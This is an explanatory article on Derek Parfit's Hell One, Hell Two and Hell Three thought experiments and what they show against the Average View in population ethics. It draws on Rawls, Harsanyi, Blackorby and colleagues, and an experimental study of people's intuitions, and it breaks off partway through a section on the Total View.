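# Parfit's Hell One, Hell Two and Hell Three: the Average View and lives worse than nothing

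## What are the three cases, and where did Parfit publish them?

Hell One, Hell Two and Hell Three are thought experiments in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that asks how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Derek Parfit (1942–2017), a British philosopher at All Souls College, Oxford, published them in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). All or nearly all of the people in them have lives that Parfit calls "much worse than nothing". He used the cases to test principles about how many people there should be, above all the view that an outcome is better when people are better off on average.

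A life is worse than nothing when it is so bad that, for the sake of the person living it, it would have been better never lived. Parfit's plainest example is the Wretched Child, in which a woman knows that any child she has will be so diseased that he never develops, lives only a few years, and suffers pain that no one can wholly relieve. Parfit expected some readers to object to the phrase "worse than nothing", but he thought they would still agree that knowingly conceiving this child would be wrong, mainly because of how the child's life would go.

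To compare populations, philosophers place each life on a scale of well-being with a zero point. In the 1981 review essay *Problems of Population Theory*, Jeff McMahan describes a life at zero as "neither preferable to nor any worse than no life at all". Lives above zero are worth living, and lives below it are worse than nothing. Someone who thinks that friendship or achievement makes a life go well, whether or not it is pleasant, can use the same scale, because zero need not be the point where pleasure and pain cancel out.

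An old puzzle about the zero point is that a person who never exists has no well-being, so it is odd to call that person's condition better or worse than anything. Jan Narveson pressed this worry. McMahan answers that the zero means there was no well-being, good or bad, before conception, and does not describe the condition of a possible person. Parfit avoids the puzzle in another way, by claiming that starting a life can be *bad for* the person who lives it, even if it makes no sense to say that never existing would have been *better for* them. The Hells require only this claim, because we can judge that fifty years of agony are bad for the person in agony without imagining what non-existence is like.

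### The Average View and the Total View

Suppose that n people ever live in some outcome, and that their lifetime levels of well-being are w₁, w₂ and so on up to wₙ, with bad lives entering as negative numbers. The two main views then rank outcomes by these quantities:

Total View: w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Average View: (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

Parfit also calls them the Total Principle and the Average Principle. Each includes the clause "other things equal", which allows for justice, rights and whatever else might matter. Each has a hedonist version, which counts only happiness and suffering, and another version, which counts whatever makes life worth living.

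The online textbook chapter *Population Ethics* compares world A, which has 100 people at level 10, with world B, which has 200 people at level 5. Both contain 1,000 units of well-being, so they are equally good on the Total View. A is better on the Average View because its average level is 10 rather than 5. If everyone in B were at level 6, B would be better on the Total View, but A would still be better on the Average View. Parfit thought that people can compare lives only roughly, but he used exact levels because they make the questions clearer.

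The Average View's implications depend on whose lives are counted. Some economists and philosophers have counted only the people alive after a decision takes effect, which implies that killing everyone except the happiest would be an improvement, since the average among the survivors would go up. Parfit avoids this result by averaging over every life that is ever lived. McMahan explains that a murdered person is then still counted in the number of people, but the good years they would have had are missing from the total. Killing someone with a good life ahead of them therefore lowers the average.

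People usually want an alternative to the Total View because it implies what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. If ten billion people all have an excellent quality of life, the Total View implies that some much larger population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living, because enough tiny amounts of well-being add up to more than any fixed sum. Henry Sidgwick had noticed this implication in the nineteenth century, as *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* points out, but Parfit's writing made it famous. Parfit (2016) was still working on it more than thirty years after the book, in *Can we avoid the repugnant conclusion?*. The Average View avoids the conclusion because a population whose members are all at level 1 has an average of 1, however large it is.

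### The wording of the cases

Hell One and Hell Two first appear together on page 393 of *Reasons and Persons*, in section 133. Parfit is discussing the veil of ignorance, a device for impartial choice in which people choose in their own interest without knowing who they will be. He uses the two Hells to show that the device goes wrong when the question is how many people there should be.

The setting is the last generation in human history, before the sun explodes and ends everything. Parfit says he chose the last generation for simplicity. There are no effects on later people to consider. History might end in either of two ways.

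In Hell One, this last generation has only ten people, all of them innocent. Each is in great agony for fifty years and has a life much worse than nothing. All ten would commit suicide if they could.

In Hell Two, the last generation consists of ten million people, also innocent. Each suffers agony just as intense as in Hell One, but for one day less than fifty years.

Parfit describes the cases briefly, and most of the details matter. The victims are innocent, so nobody can reply that they deserve their suffering. The line about suicide shows that the sufferers themselves judge their lives to be worse than nothing. Without it, that judgment might look like an outsider's guess about what is bearable. The line also implies that they cannot kill themselves, which explains why the agony can last for fifty years. Because the agony is equally intense in Hell One and Hell Two, the cases differ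 in only two ways that matter. Hell Two has a million times as many people, and each of them suffers for one day less out of roughly 18,000, a reduction that Parfit puts at less than 0.01 per cent of each person's suffering.

Parfit prints the pair again on page 406, in section 138, under the joint name "The Two Hells". The descriptions are the same except that they no longer mention the sun. This time he uses the comparison against the Average View itself and against a narrower claim about the quality of life. He returns to it on page 416, in his summary of the chapter, as an objection to a relative of the Average View that ranks outcomes by the average benefit each person gets from existing.

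Hell Three is on page 422, in the following chapter. It is the last of a series of objections to the Average View in section 143. Parfit writes it in the first person plural, placing himself and the reader among the victims. Sadistic tyrants torment the rest of the population, a majority whose lives are much worse than nothing. The victims would choose suicide but have no way to carry it out. The tyrants say, truthfully, that if the victims have children, they will make these children suffer slightly less. Parfit argues that, on the Average View, the victims ought to have the children.

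"Slightly less" must mean less than the parents suffer, or the case would have no point. The children would still have lives much worse than nothing. Parfit mentions no benefit to the parents, and the tyrants are telling the truth, so they would keep their word.

The Two Hells are complete alternatives, with either ten people suffering or ten million. In Hell Three, the suffering population already exists and the question is whether to enlarge it. Hell Three is also much less exact, since Parfit does not say how many tyrants and victims there are or how well the tyrants live, all of which affect the average.

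### Before and after *Reasons and Persons*

Parfit argued against averaging before he published the book. McMahan quotes from an unpublished 1973 draft, "Overpopulation", in which Parfit argued that a fall in the average is no objection when it "involves no loss of any kind, but mere addition". If extra people have lives worth living and do no harm to anyone else, it is hard to see why it is bad that they lower the average.

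Parfit (1982), in *Future generations*, discussed the Average Principle again, along with the Repugnant Conclusion and the puzzle about adding people. This article is arguably a source for the chapter that contains Hell Three, since Parfit writes in an endnote there that the chapter's first part repeats the article. The endnote does not list the repeated passages, so we can't tell from it whether any version of Hell Three was in print before 1984.

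Parfit's later essay, *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986), is a likelier source of confusion. It contains none of the three Hells, though a reader could reasonably assume it does, because its twenty pages cover much of the same ground as *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit's opening note describes the first half as a summary of the book's longer discussion. The essay came out in Peter Singer's anthology *Applied Ethics*, according to the bibliography *Derek Parfit*, and a 2004 collection on the Repugnant Conclusion reprinted it.

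The essay refers to the three Hells only in footnote 10 on page 158, and doesn't name them there. In the footnote, Parfit defends the claim that one imaginary future is in no way worse than another with far fewer people. He concedes that it is worse by the Average Principle, but replies that the principle could also imply that it would be best if, from now on, only Norwegians had children. For further objections to the principle, he refers the reader to section 143 of the book, which contains Hell Three. He then considers someone who would choose the smaller population from behind a veil of ignorance, and for objections to that he refers the reader to section 133, which contains Hell One and Hell Two.

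### A + Hell

The essay contains one hell case, on page 152, which Parfit calls "A + Hell". It is similar enough to Hell One, Hell Two and Hell Three that readers could mistake it for one of them, but it belongs to an argument known as the Mere Addition Paradox.

The argument starts from A, a population in which everyone has a high quality of life. A+ contains the same people with the same quality of life, plus a second group who are worse off but whose lives are still well worth living. The groups live on opposite sides of an ocean that nobody has crossed, so neither knows of the other and no one has treated anyone unjustly. Parfit asks whether A+ is worse than A, and whether it would have been better if the second group had never existed.

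Some readers will say that they have no view on how A+ compares with A, or that the question has no answer, because the two outcomes contain different numbers of people. Parfit uses A + Hell to respond to these readers. In this case, the second group consists of innocent people who are being tortured and whose lives are far below zero. They all want to die, but their torturers prevent them from killing themselves. Parfit expects everyone to agree that A + Hell is worse than A, and that it would have been better if the tortured group had never existed. Anyone who agrees has compared two outcomes with different numbers of people, so they can't refuse to compare A+ with A just because the numbers differ.

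The case plays no further part in the argument. Parfit thinks that most people, once they compare A+ with A, cannot honestly say that A+ is worse. He then introduces B, which has as many people as A+ and twice as many as A. Everyone in B is equally well off, but worse off than anyone in A. He argues that B is better than A+, since the worse-off half gain more than the better-off half lose and the inequality disappears. But if B is better than A+, and A+ is not worse than A, then B cannot be worse than A, yet most people believe that it is.

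A + Hell shows that a difference in numbers is not enough to make two outcomes incomparable, though it does not show that every such comparison has a precise answer. McMahan reports Ronald Dworkin's point that A+ might be not worse than A without being at least as good as A, because the two may be only partly comparable. Many people also believe that a child's prospective misery is a reason not to have the child, while a child's prospective happiness is no reason to have it. They will readily condemn A + Hell and see nothing good in the extra lives in A+. Their view is compatible with Parfit's argument, which relies only on the claim that A+ is not worse.

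A + Hell could not have replaced the three Hells in the book, because the Average View and the Total View agree about it. If 100 tortured people at level −5 are added to 100 people at level 10, the total drops from 1,000 to 500 and the average from 10 to 2.5, so the addition makes things worse on either view. To separate the two views, Parfit needed extra sufferers who do not lower the average, which requires the existing people to be suffering at least as badly.

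## What does the comparison of Hell One with Hell Two show?

Fifty years is about 18,262.5 days, so each person in Hell Two suffers for 18,261.5 days, or 0.0055 per cent less than each person in Hell One. Multiplying the days each person suffers by the number of people gives the total agony in each outcome, in person-days.

| | People | Days of agony each | Person-days of agony |
|---|---|---|---|
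| Hell One | 10 | 18,262.5 | 182,625 |
| Hell Two | 10,000,000 | 18,261.5 | 182,615,000,000 |

Hell Two contains about 999,945 times as much agony as Hell One. If each day of agony counts as −1 and nothing else in these lives counts, the average is −18,262.5 in Hell One and −18,261.5 in Hell Two. Hell Two is therefore better on the Average View but far worse on the Total View.

The two views would conflict even if Hell Two had only eleven people. It would then contain 200,876.5 person-days of agony, more than Hell One, but its average would be better because each person would suffer for one day less. With ten billion people, Hell Two would still be better on the Average View by the same margin.

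These averages cover only the last generation, but Parfit holds that the Average View should count every life that is ever lived, and he does not mention the problem this raises. Suppose that 100 billion people lived before the last generation, with lives that averaged zero. The ten people in Hell One would lower the average for all of history to about −0.0000018, and the ten million in Hell Two would lower it to about −1.83. The Average View then implies, as the Total View does, that Hell Two is much worse. The same conclusion follows whenever earlier people were, on average, better off than the victims.

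The end of a long human history is therefore an awkward setting for the case. The objection works if we compare populations within a single period, as Parfit does for most of this part of his book. It also works against the all-of-history version if we suppose that nobody else ever lives. The online discussion *Average utilitarianism must be correct?* later states the objection in this form, comparing a population of one person, whose life is constant torture, with a population of millions whose lives are only slightly less bad.

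### How the veil of ignorance leads to average utility

Parfit first used the two Hells against the veil of ignorance, a method for choosing moral principles that had given the Average View much of its support. In 1953 the economist John Harsanyi described one version, a model in which you judge a society as if you had the same probability of ending up in anybody's place. He told d'Aspremont and Hammond (2021), in the interview *John C. Harsanyi*, that he was answering a remark by Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage that the utilities economists use to study risk-taking could not be used in the traditional way in ethics. He learned only later that another economist, William Vickrey, had anticipated some of his model.

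If you have an equal chance of being each person, the value of your prospects is the average of everyone's utility. Harsanyi drew this conclusion in 1955. The forum post *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes the passage, which identifies social welfare with "the arithmetical mean" of individual utilities, but uses one of his theorems to support *total* utilitarianism. Both readings are possible because the mean and the sum rank outcomes identically when the number of people is fixed. Harsanyi (2008) makes the same point in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* and names the analysis of population policies as an exception.

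The philosopher John Rawls took up that exception in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first published in 1971). He asks which principle people would choose for their society from behind a veil of ignorance. If institutions affect the size of families, the total principle favours a growing population as long as average welfare falls slowly enough, however low it ends up. Rawls thinks the choosers would reject this. Because they want to advance their own interests rather than maximise total welfare, they would prefer to guarantee a minimum level of average welfare.

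He then reconstructs the argument for the average principle in steps. Someone is choosing which of several societies to join. At first they know their own talents and can predict how they would fare in each one. Then they become unsure what role their talents would bring them, so they have to weigh the possible positions by their chances of reaching them. Finally they know nothing about their abilities, position or preferences, and assume that they are equally likely to be any of the n members. Their prospect is then

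(1/n)u₁ + (1/n)u₂ + … + (1/n)uₙ,

which is just the average.

Rawls rejected this argument, objecting that the choosers have no evidence that the chances are equal, and that the sum combines values drawn from different people's preferences, so it does not express any one person's view of their prospects. He thought the choosers would instead protect their basic liberties and a satisfactory minimum.

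Neither objection matters much in the Hells. Everyone within a given Hell suffers equally, so the chances of being one victim or another do not matter. All the victims would rather be dead, so their preferences do not conflict on this point. Someone certain to be in one of the two Hells will suffer one day less in Hell Two, whoever they turn out to be.

The choice would be the same under maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which Rawls used as a guide to choice behind the veil. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) reports a more general doubt about how anyone could know that all free and rational people would accept either thinker's principles. In this case, though, it is easy to predict what self-interested people would choose, and Parfit objects to the moral conclusion that follows from their choice under this method.

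### The chooser who might never exist

Before he introduces the Hells, Parfit argues that the method is not impartial when the choice affects how many people will exist. The veil is supposed to stop us from favouring ourselves, so if a principle would disadvantage women, we have to choose without knowing our sex. A principle about population affects who will exist, so a chooser who is certain to exist is like one who is certain to be a man when choosing a principle that would harm women. Parfit credits this objection to several earlier writers, including Brian Barry.

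Some writers had proposed a repair, in which the chooser does not know whether they will ever exist. It is easy to see why this is supposed to favour the Total View. Imagine a fixed pool of N possible people, of whom n will exist, and let W be the sum of their well-being. A chooser who is equally likely to be anyone in the pool has an n/N chance of existing, and if they exist they can expect the average, W/n. If never existing counts as zero, their prospect is

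(n/N) × (W/n) = W/N.

N is the same for every outcome, so the chooser ranks outcomes by the total. If the pool is ten million people, the chooser in Hell One has a one-in-a-million chance of fifty years of agony, or an expected 26 minutes. In Hell Two the chooser is certain to suffer for fifty years minus a day. A chooser behind the repaired veil would therefore strongly prefer Hell One.

Parfit rejects the repair. He says that we can imagine a different history in which we never existed, but we cannot suppose that in the *actual* history we might turn out never to exist. He concludes that the question of what it would be rational to choose on that supposition has no answer, and that the method cannot plausibly be used for principles about population.

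This objection assumes that the chooser is choosing for themselves. A trustee acting for a possible person can consider the chance that this person will never exist without doubting the trustee's own existence. But the principle that results depends on how the trustee values non-existence. Counting it as zero leads to the Total View, while declining to give it any value, even zero, and considering only the cases in which the person exists leads back to the Average View.

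A defender of the original method might reject the charge of partiality and continue to assume that the chooser will certainly exist. Parfit uses the two Hells to answer this defender. The chooser prefers Hell Two to avoid one day of agony, but Parfit denies that Satan would be acting less badly if he brought it about. Although Hell Two is slightly better in one respect, the method ignores the vast increase in suffering, which must have at least some moral significance.

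Parfit's objection applies to Rawls only in part. Rawls says that the original position, his name for the situation of choice behind the veil, is not a gathering of everyone who might possibly live. He also declines to discuss "the ethics of creation", or how an omnipotent deity would choose the best of all possible worlds. He thinks such a choice has no definite structure because it does not take even the laws of nature as given. Parfit's question about Satan is close to the kind Rawls wanted to leave out. But Rawls did use the interests of people who already exist to prefer the average principle to the total principle when the population can vary. Parfit's objection applies to that step, even though Rawls went on to reject the average principle as well.

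Rawls's choosers also do not know which generation they belong to, and this changes the answer in Parfit's original setting. With 100 billion earlier people, a chooser who is equally likely to be anyone who ever lives has a one-in-ten-billion chance of being a victim in Hell One and about a one-in-ten-thousand chance in Hell Two, so they would choose Hell One. Parfit gets the preference for Hell Two only if the chooser knows that they will be in the last generation, or if no other generation ever exists.

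### Later work on populations of different sizes

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) extend Harsanyi's approach to populations of different sizes in *Utilitarianism with and without Expected Utility*. They prove one theorem for a fixed population and another for populations that vary. They start from a single ranking of prospects for individuals, which determines the ranking for society. If the individual ranking obeys expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, the ranking for society must order prospects by expected total utility.

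*Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) reaches a similar result by a different argument, which gives a special role to people who will exist however a gamble turns out. Under stochastic dominance, one gamble is better than another if it gives a better chance of reaching each level of welfare. The paper uses a weaker principle, which applies only when we can rearrange the possible states of the world in the same way for everyone who is sure to exist. Ranking gambles by expected average welfare violates this principle, and so does ranking them by the expected welfare of the worst-off person.

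Neither argument helps the Average View. If Parfit thought that no form of impartial reasoning about risk could be extended to population size, the arguments suggest that he concluded this too quickly. But the extensions lead to the Total View, which implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and many people had turned to the veil of ignorance hoping to avoid that conclusion.

### The case against the Average View itself

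An averagist can answer the argument so far by giving up the veil. Parfit's second use of the Hells, in section 138, is meant to avoid this reply by appealing directly to the claim that Hell Two is worse.

By this point in the book, Parfit has set out a range of views, from those on which only the quantity of well-being matters, such as the Total View, to those on which only its quality matters, such as the Average View. He illustrates the second extreme with a history in which Eve and Adam have wonderful lives, have no children, and are the only people who ever live. On the Average View, this history is better than one in which millions of people have lives that are almost as good. Parfit notes that some people accept this.

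He also describes a more modest claim, the Two-Level Quality View. On this view, it would be bad if the people who live are all worse off than all of the people who would have lived instead. For example, an outcome with everyone at level 4 is bad in this way if the alternative has everyone at level 5. If the alternative has one person at level 9 and another at level 1, the view does not apply, although the average is again 5. This is one bad feature of an outcome, and other features may outweigh it. Parfit thinks that most of us would accept the Two-Level Quality View. He suggests that people who hold the Average View may have started from it and then "rashly" changed "all" to "on average".

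This modest claim applies to the two Hells, since everyone in Hell One is worse off than everyone in Hell Two. Parfit agrees that this makes Hell One worse *in one respect*, but he denies that it makes Hell One worse overall, because Hell Two contains so much more suffering. Anyone who disagrees would have to say that beyond some point further suffering hardly matters, which he finds very implausible.

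Given his concession, the case counts only against people who think that the average, or the Two-Level Quality View, is all that matters in comparing these outcomes, and not against those who think that the average matters along with the total. Someone who adds the total to some multiple of the average will still rank Hell Two as worse, unless they think that taking one day of agony off the average outweighs an extra 182.6 billion person-days of agony.

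An averagist cannot avoid the objection by saying that the view applies only when other things are equal, and that in the Hells they are not. Parfit considers a similar defence of the Total View against the Repugnant Conclusion, and replies that the problem lies in the principle of beneficence itself, so an appeal to some other part of morality cannot solve it. The same reply works here, because the victims are equally innocent in both Hells and the obvious difference, apart from the one day, is how many people suffer. An averagist who counts that number as one of the "other things" has accepted that the average leaves out something that matters about well-being.

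An averagist who gives up the veil also gives up the contract argument, and so needs another reason to care about the average. Rawls thought the average principle lacks some of the intuitive appeal of maximising the good, and he asked how anyone could account for it without some form of contract theory. The idea that it is bad for everyone to be worse off supports only the Two-Level Quality View.

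## Why does the Average View favour having children in Hell Three?

Whether the Average View favours the births in Hell Three depends only on what an extra life does to the average. Suppose that n people have an average level of A, so that their total is nA, and that one more person is born at level w while everyone else's level stays the same. Then

new average = (nA + w) / (n + 1)

change in the average = (w − A) / (n + 1)

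Since n + 1 is positive, the average rises exactly when w is greater than A. The zero point does not appear in the formula, so a life worse than nothing raises the average whenever the existing average is even lower.

Economists use the term "critical level" for the level of lifetime well-being at which an extra life makes an outcome neither better nor worse. In *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001) point out that on the Average View the critical level is the existing average. In their example, two people have lifetime levels of 6 and −14. The average is −4, so on the Average View adding a third person at −2 makes the outcome better.

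Parfit gives no numbers for Hell Three, so suppose there are 995 victims at −100 and five tyrants at +50. The total is −99,250 and the average is −99.25. The victims then have 1,000 children, and the tyrants keep their promise by holding the children at −99. The total falls to −198,250, but the average rises to −99.125. On the Average View this is an improvement, although nobody who already existed has gained anything and 1,000 more people are in torment.

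The average would rise even if the births made the parents' lives slightly worse. If each of the 995 victims dropped from −100 to −100.1, the average after the births would be about −99.17, still higher than the original −99.25.

### The tyrants and the dead

If the population of 1,000 included 10 tyrants instead of five, the average would start at −98.5, and adding the same 1,000 children would lower it to −98.75. The Average View would then imply that the victims should not have children.

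The children raise the average only if the reduction in suffering that the tyrants offer exceeds the tyrants' share of the population multiplied by the gap between tyrants and victims. In this example the reduction is 1 and the gap is 150, so fewer than one person in 150 can be a tyrant, which means at most six in 1,000. The result also depends on how much the tyrants enjoy themselves. If the original five tyrants were at +100 instead of +50, the average would be exactly −99 and the children would not change it.

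Parfit's claim that having the children would raise the average is therefore not true of every situation that fits his description. We can easily repair the case by making the tyrants rarer or their offer more generous. But needing this repair is awkward for the Average View, since the number of tyrants and how much they enjoy life seem irrelevant to whether their victims should have children.

Dead people can also change the answer, as they can in the Two Hells. If we add three people from an earlier age whose lives were exactly neutral to the example with five tyrants, the average rises to about −98.95, so children at −99 would lower it. If the Average View covers all of history, Hell Three produces Parfit's result only when earlier lives were, on the whole, about as bad as the victims' lives.

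Parfit could ignore this when discussing Hell Three because, earlier in section 143, he had objected to the version of the Average View that covers all of history.

### Egypt, France and Euclid

Parfit objects that this version makes the distant past relevant to whether we should have children. If the Ancient Egyptians had a very high quality of life, a child born now is more likely to lower the average for all of history, so the birth is more likely to be bad. Parfit argues that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to this decision.

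An averagist might exclude the dead and count only people who are alive now or will live later. Parfit answers with a case called How Only France Survives. In one future, people in every nation come to have lives well worth living, and the French are the best off. In another, a disease makes nearly everyone sterile, and French scientists can produce only enough of the antidote for France. All other nations die out, and the French are slightly worse off than in the first future because they can no longer import new foreign art, literature or technology. The average is still higher in the second future, because billions of people who would have had good lives, though not as good as French lives, never exist.

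This version also makes the distant future relevant. If people many centuries from now will have extremely good lives, a child born today is more likely to lower the average. Parfit thinks a further revision could avoid this, though probably only by drawing an arbitrary line. His endnotes refer readers to McMahan on this point and credit McMahan in connection with the claim that it is not bad to lower the average merely by adding good lives.

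Wherever averagists draw the line between lives that count and lives that don't, they must still count lives that overlap in time. Parfit then introduces Hell Three, whose tyrants, victims and children all overlap. If averagists exclude past lives, their view favours having children in Hell Three, provided that the tyrants are few enough. If they include past lives, they may avoid this result, but then whether we should have children now depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

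Blackorby and colleagues give another example of how the Average View's verdicts depend on unrelated lives. A parent at level 6 has a disabled child who will be at level 0 without extra resources. The parent can spend the resources on this child, who would then reach 5, or have a second child at 6 and leave the first at 0. The only other person who ever lives is Euclid, who is long dead. If Euclid's life was at 4, the average is 5 if the parent helps the first child and 4 if the parent has the second, so on the Average View it is better to help. If Euclid's life was at −10, the averages are 1/3 and 1/2, so it is better to have the second child.

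They propose a principle called existence independence to rule this out. It requires that the ranking of two outcomes should not depend on the existence or welfare of people who exist and are equally well off in both. They also defend it on the practical ground that we know very little about how many people lived in the distant past or how well their lives went.

An averagist can object that this principle is too strong. Many people think that equality matters, and they must consider how well off others are before deciding how good it is to benefit one person. Parfit himself thinks that inequality among people who already exist can make an outcome worse. If other lives are sometimes relevant, the Egyptian example can't refute the Average View just by showing that other lives matter on this view.

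Hell Three is harder to answer in this way. The Average View implies both that the value of a child's life depends on other lives and that creating a life of torment makes things better when those other lives are bad enough. Someone could accept that the Egyptians matter and still find the second implication impossible to believe.

### The negative expansion principle

In Hell Three, the Average View violates the "negative expansion principle", which Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005) state in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*. According to this principle, any outcome is better than the same outcome with one extra person whose life is below zero, as long as nobody else is affected. The Total View satisfies it, because adding a negative number always lowers a sum. The Average View violates it whenever the existing average is negative, because adding a life between that average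 and zero raises the average.

This objection is easy to confuse with another objection to the Average View, which the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named the Sadistic Conclusion. It says that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with *good* lives. Suppose that 100 people are at level 10. Adding one person at −10 reduces the average to about 9.8, while adding 100 people at level 1 reduces it to 5.5. The Average View therefore implies that it is better to add the person with the bad life.

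In this example the existing people are well off, and on the Average View both additions make the outcome worse. The negative expansion principle compares adding a bad life with adding nobody, so a view can satisfy it and still imply the Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose we subtract 2 from each person's level before adding the levels up. Every life below zero then makes the outcome worse, as the principle requires. But adding one person at −1 lowers the total by 3, while adding four people at +1 lowers it by 4, so adding the one bad life is better than adding the four good ones.

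Both problems can arise in Hell Three. Adding the 1,000 children at −99 raised the average by 0.125. If the victims could instead have one child at +1, it would rise by only about 0.1. On the Average View, it is therefore better for them to have 1,000 children in torment than one child whose life is worth living.

Blackorby and colleagues define the Sadistic Conclusion differently, as a comparison between a population in which everyone has a bad life and one in which everyone has a good life. On the Average View, the population with bad lives is never better, because a negative average is always below a positive one. When they write that the Average View avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, they mean this version, so they do not contradict the examples above.

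### What can a defender say?

Parfit writes that on the Average View the victims "ought to have these children". An averagist might reply that the view ranks outcomes and does not tell anyone what to do, so having the children could make the outcome better and still be wrong, perhaps because it would wrong the children. But this reply leaves the ranking in place. If the victims conceived by accident, the averagist would still have to say that the births made things better, and that a well-meaning observer should, other things equal, be glad of them.

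Grill (2023), in *Sum of Averages*, revises the Average View. On the Sum of Averages View, we calculate the average for each generation or birth cohort and add these averages together. Each life belongs to the time at which it starts. This is meant to avoid the Egyptology objection, because a child born today does not change the average for people born in ancient Egypt.

This also avoids the problem in Hell Three when the children form a new cohort, but the problem can recur within a cohort. If the 1,000 existing people form one cohort and the children form the next, the sum goes from −99.25 to −198.25, so the births make things much worse. But once one child has been born at −99, the number of further children at that level doesn't matter, because another 999 leave the cohort's average at −99. If the first child is born at −100 instead, a second child at −99 in the same cohort raises its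 average to −99.5, which is an improvement on this view.

In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears object to Grill's view on similar grounds. They argue that it escapes the Egyptology objection only on the most literal reading, because the value of adding a life still depends on other lives that seem irrelevant.

Pressman (2015), in *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism*, acknowledges a near consensus that the Average View is absurd but argues that it is the theory of population ethics we should endorse. He begins by pointing out that seemingly every such theory has unpalatable implications. An averagist can reply to Hell Three on the same grounds, arguing that one absurd result is not enough to refute a theory if its rivals have absurd results too. The Total View, for example, implies the Repugnant Conclusion.

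This is a reasonable way to argue, but defenders of the Total View can use it too. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, accepts the Repugnant Conclusion and argues that opposition to it rests on a bare appeal to intuition, which several factors may distort. One plausible factor is size, since the conclusion concerns populations too large for anyone to picture. Hell Three does not have this weakness, because it can be described with only two people, whom anyone can imagine. If one person at −100 has a child at −99, the average rises from −100 to −99.5, so having the child is better on the Average View.

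We can also avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without accepting the result in Hell Three. Blackorby and colleagues describe views that avoid that conclusion and satisfy the negative expansion principle, including the one sketched above that subtracts a fixed amount from each person's level. These views have other objectionable implications, such as the Sadistic Conclusion, but the Average View also implies that conclusion when applied to adding people. To defend the Average View by comparing implications, an averagist would need to show that these rivals have some other implication at least as bad as favouring Hell Three's births.

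### Do people actually reject the births?

Parfit calls the result absurd and expects readers to agree. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, tested judgments of this kind in nine experiments with 5,776 participants in total. For Study 3d, the experiment closest to Hell Three, they recruited 613 Americans online. They analysed the responses of 482, excluding people who failed an attention check or would not accept that lives above zero are worth living and lives below zero are not.

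Participants saw a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best happiness imaginable. Those in the unhappy condition compared a civilisation of 1,000 people at −100 with one that had another 1,000 people at −10, −50 or −90. The two groups in the larger civilisation lived too far apart ever to meet, so that inequality between them would not be an issue. Participants judged which civilisation would be better if only one could exist. The researchers told half of them to follow their gut reaction and the other half to think long and hard.

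In the table, a rating of 1 means that the larger civilisation is much better, as the Average View implies, 4 means that the two are equally good, and 7 means that the smaller one is much better. The smaller civilisation has an average of −100 and a total of −100,000.

| Level of the extra 1,000 people | Average with them | Total with them | Mean rating, gut reaction | Mean rating, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
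| −10 | −55 | −110,000 | 2.27 | 2.46 |
| −50 | −75 | −150,000 | 2.61 | 2.98 |
| −90 | −95 | −190,000 | 3.30 | 3.65 |

All six means are below 4, so participants tended to prefer the civilisation with more suffering people. The preference was weakest when the extra people were at −90. This comparison is the closest of the three to Hell Three, where the children suffer only slightly less than their parents, and under reflection participants rated the two civilisations nearly equal on average. Participants might reject the births if the children were at −99, but the study did not test this.

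The effect of reflection is less certain than the paper's summary suggests. When participants who compared happy civilisations were pooled with those who compared unhappy ones, those who reflected gave answers closer to the Total View (p = .005). But among those who judged unhappy civilisations, the overall mean rose only from 2.73 to 3.03, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = .51). They still leaned towards the Average View after reflection.

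The same participants answered differently when Caviola and colleagues asked them, more generally, how good or bad it is for new people with lives not worth living to come into existence if they are less unhappy than the current average. On average, participants thought it was bad, rating it 3.31 on a scale where 4 is neutral and lower numbers are worse. About 35 per cent of those in the unhappy condition agreed with the Average View in the concrete comparisons but with the Total View on this general question.

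The wording may explain the conflict. The concrete task described two complete civilisations, so participants may have judged each one by how bad life there typically is, while the general question drew their attention to the new people. Caviola and colleagues also suggest that people may replace a hard question about a population with an easier one about a single life containing the same mixture of happiness and suffering. If that life has a fixed length, making half of it less painful is clearly an improvement. But the extra people in Study 3d add suffering without replacing anyone's worse suffering. The comparison with a single life leaves out this added suffering, which was Parfit's concern.

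A preference for larger civilisations may also have affected the results. In Study 3a, when everyone's life was neutral, participants leaned towards a population of 10,000 over one of 1,000, with a mean of 4.65 where 4 is no preference. In Study 3d, the same preference would make the larger unhappy civilisation look better and push people away from the Average View when the lives are happy. This fits the finding that participants leaned more strongly towards the Average View for unhappy populations than for happy ones. It cannot be the whole explanation, because in Study 3a people preferred the smaller population when everyone in both was equally unhappy.

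That preference also shows that participants were not strict averagists, who would be indifferent between two populations with the same average. Study 3c included a comparison much closer to the Two Hells, between 1,000 people at −100 and 100,000 people at −90. Participants leaned towards the smaller population, as Parfit would, with means of 4.34 for gut reactions and 4.76 after reflection. They seem to have given some weight to both the average and the total, and more weight to a hundredfold increase in the number of sufferers than to a doubling.

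The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, obtained two evaluations of the paper, neither of them a replication. Reinstein, in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, calls the work "a strong start" but thinks it needs follow-up before anyone can be confident about what people in general believe. He reports that one anonymous evaluator raised concerns that might make any such exercise less meaningful. The other, Stijn Bruers, had only weak confidence in a separate finding about adding one happy or unhappy person. According to *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, Bruers expected those judgments to depend strongly on which populations people could choose between. Study 3d may have the same weakness, since its participants chose between two possible civilisations, whereas the victims in Hell Three already exist and must decide whether to have children.

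## Do the Total View and mixed views rank such lives better?

The Total View gives the answers Parfit wants in all three cases. On this view, Hell Two is far worse than Hell One, and the births in Hell Three make things worse.

But the Total View has its own problem with bad lives. Imagine 300 million people whose lives are ordinary in most ways but contain slightly more bad than good, with the excess in each life as bad as one minute of agony. The ten people in Hell One suffer about 263 million minutes of agony between them, so the Total View implies that Hell One is better than a world of these 300 million people, whose lives are almost worth living.

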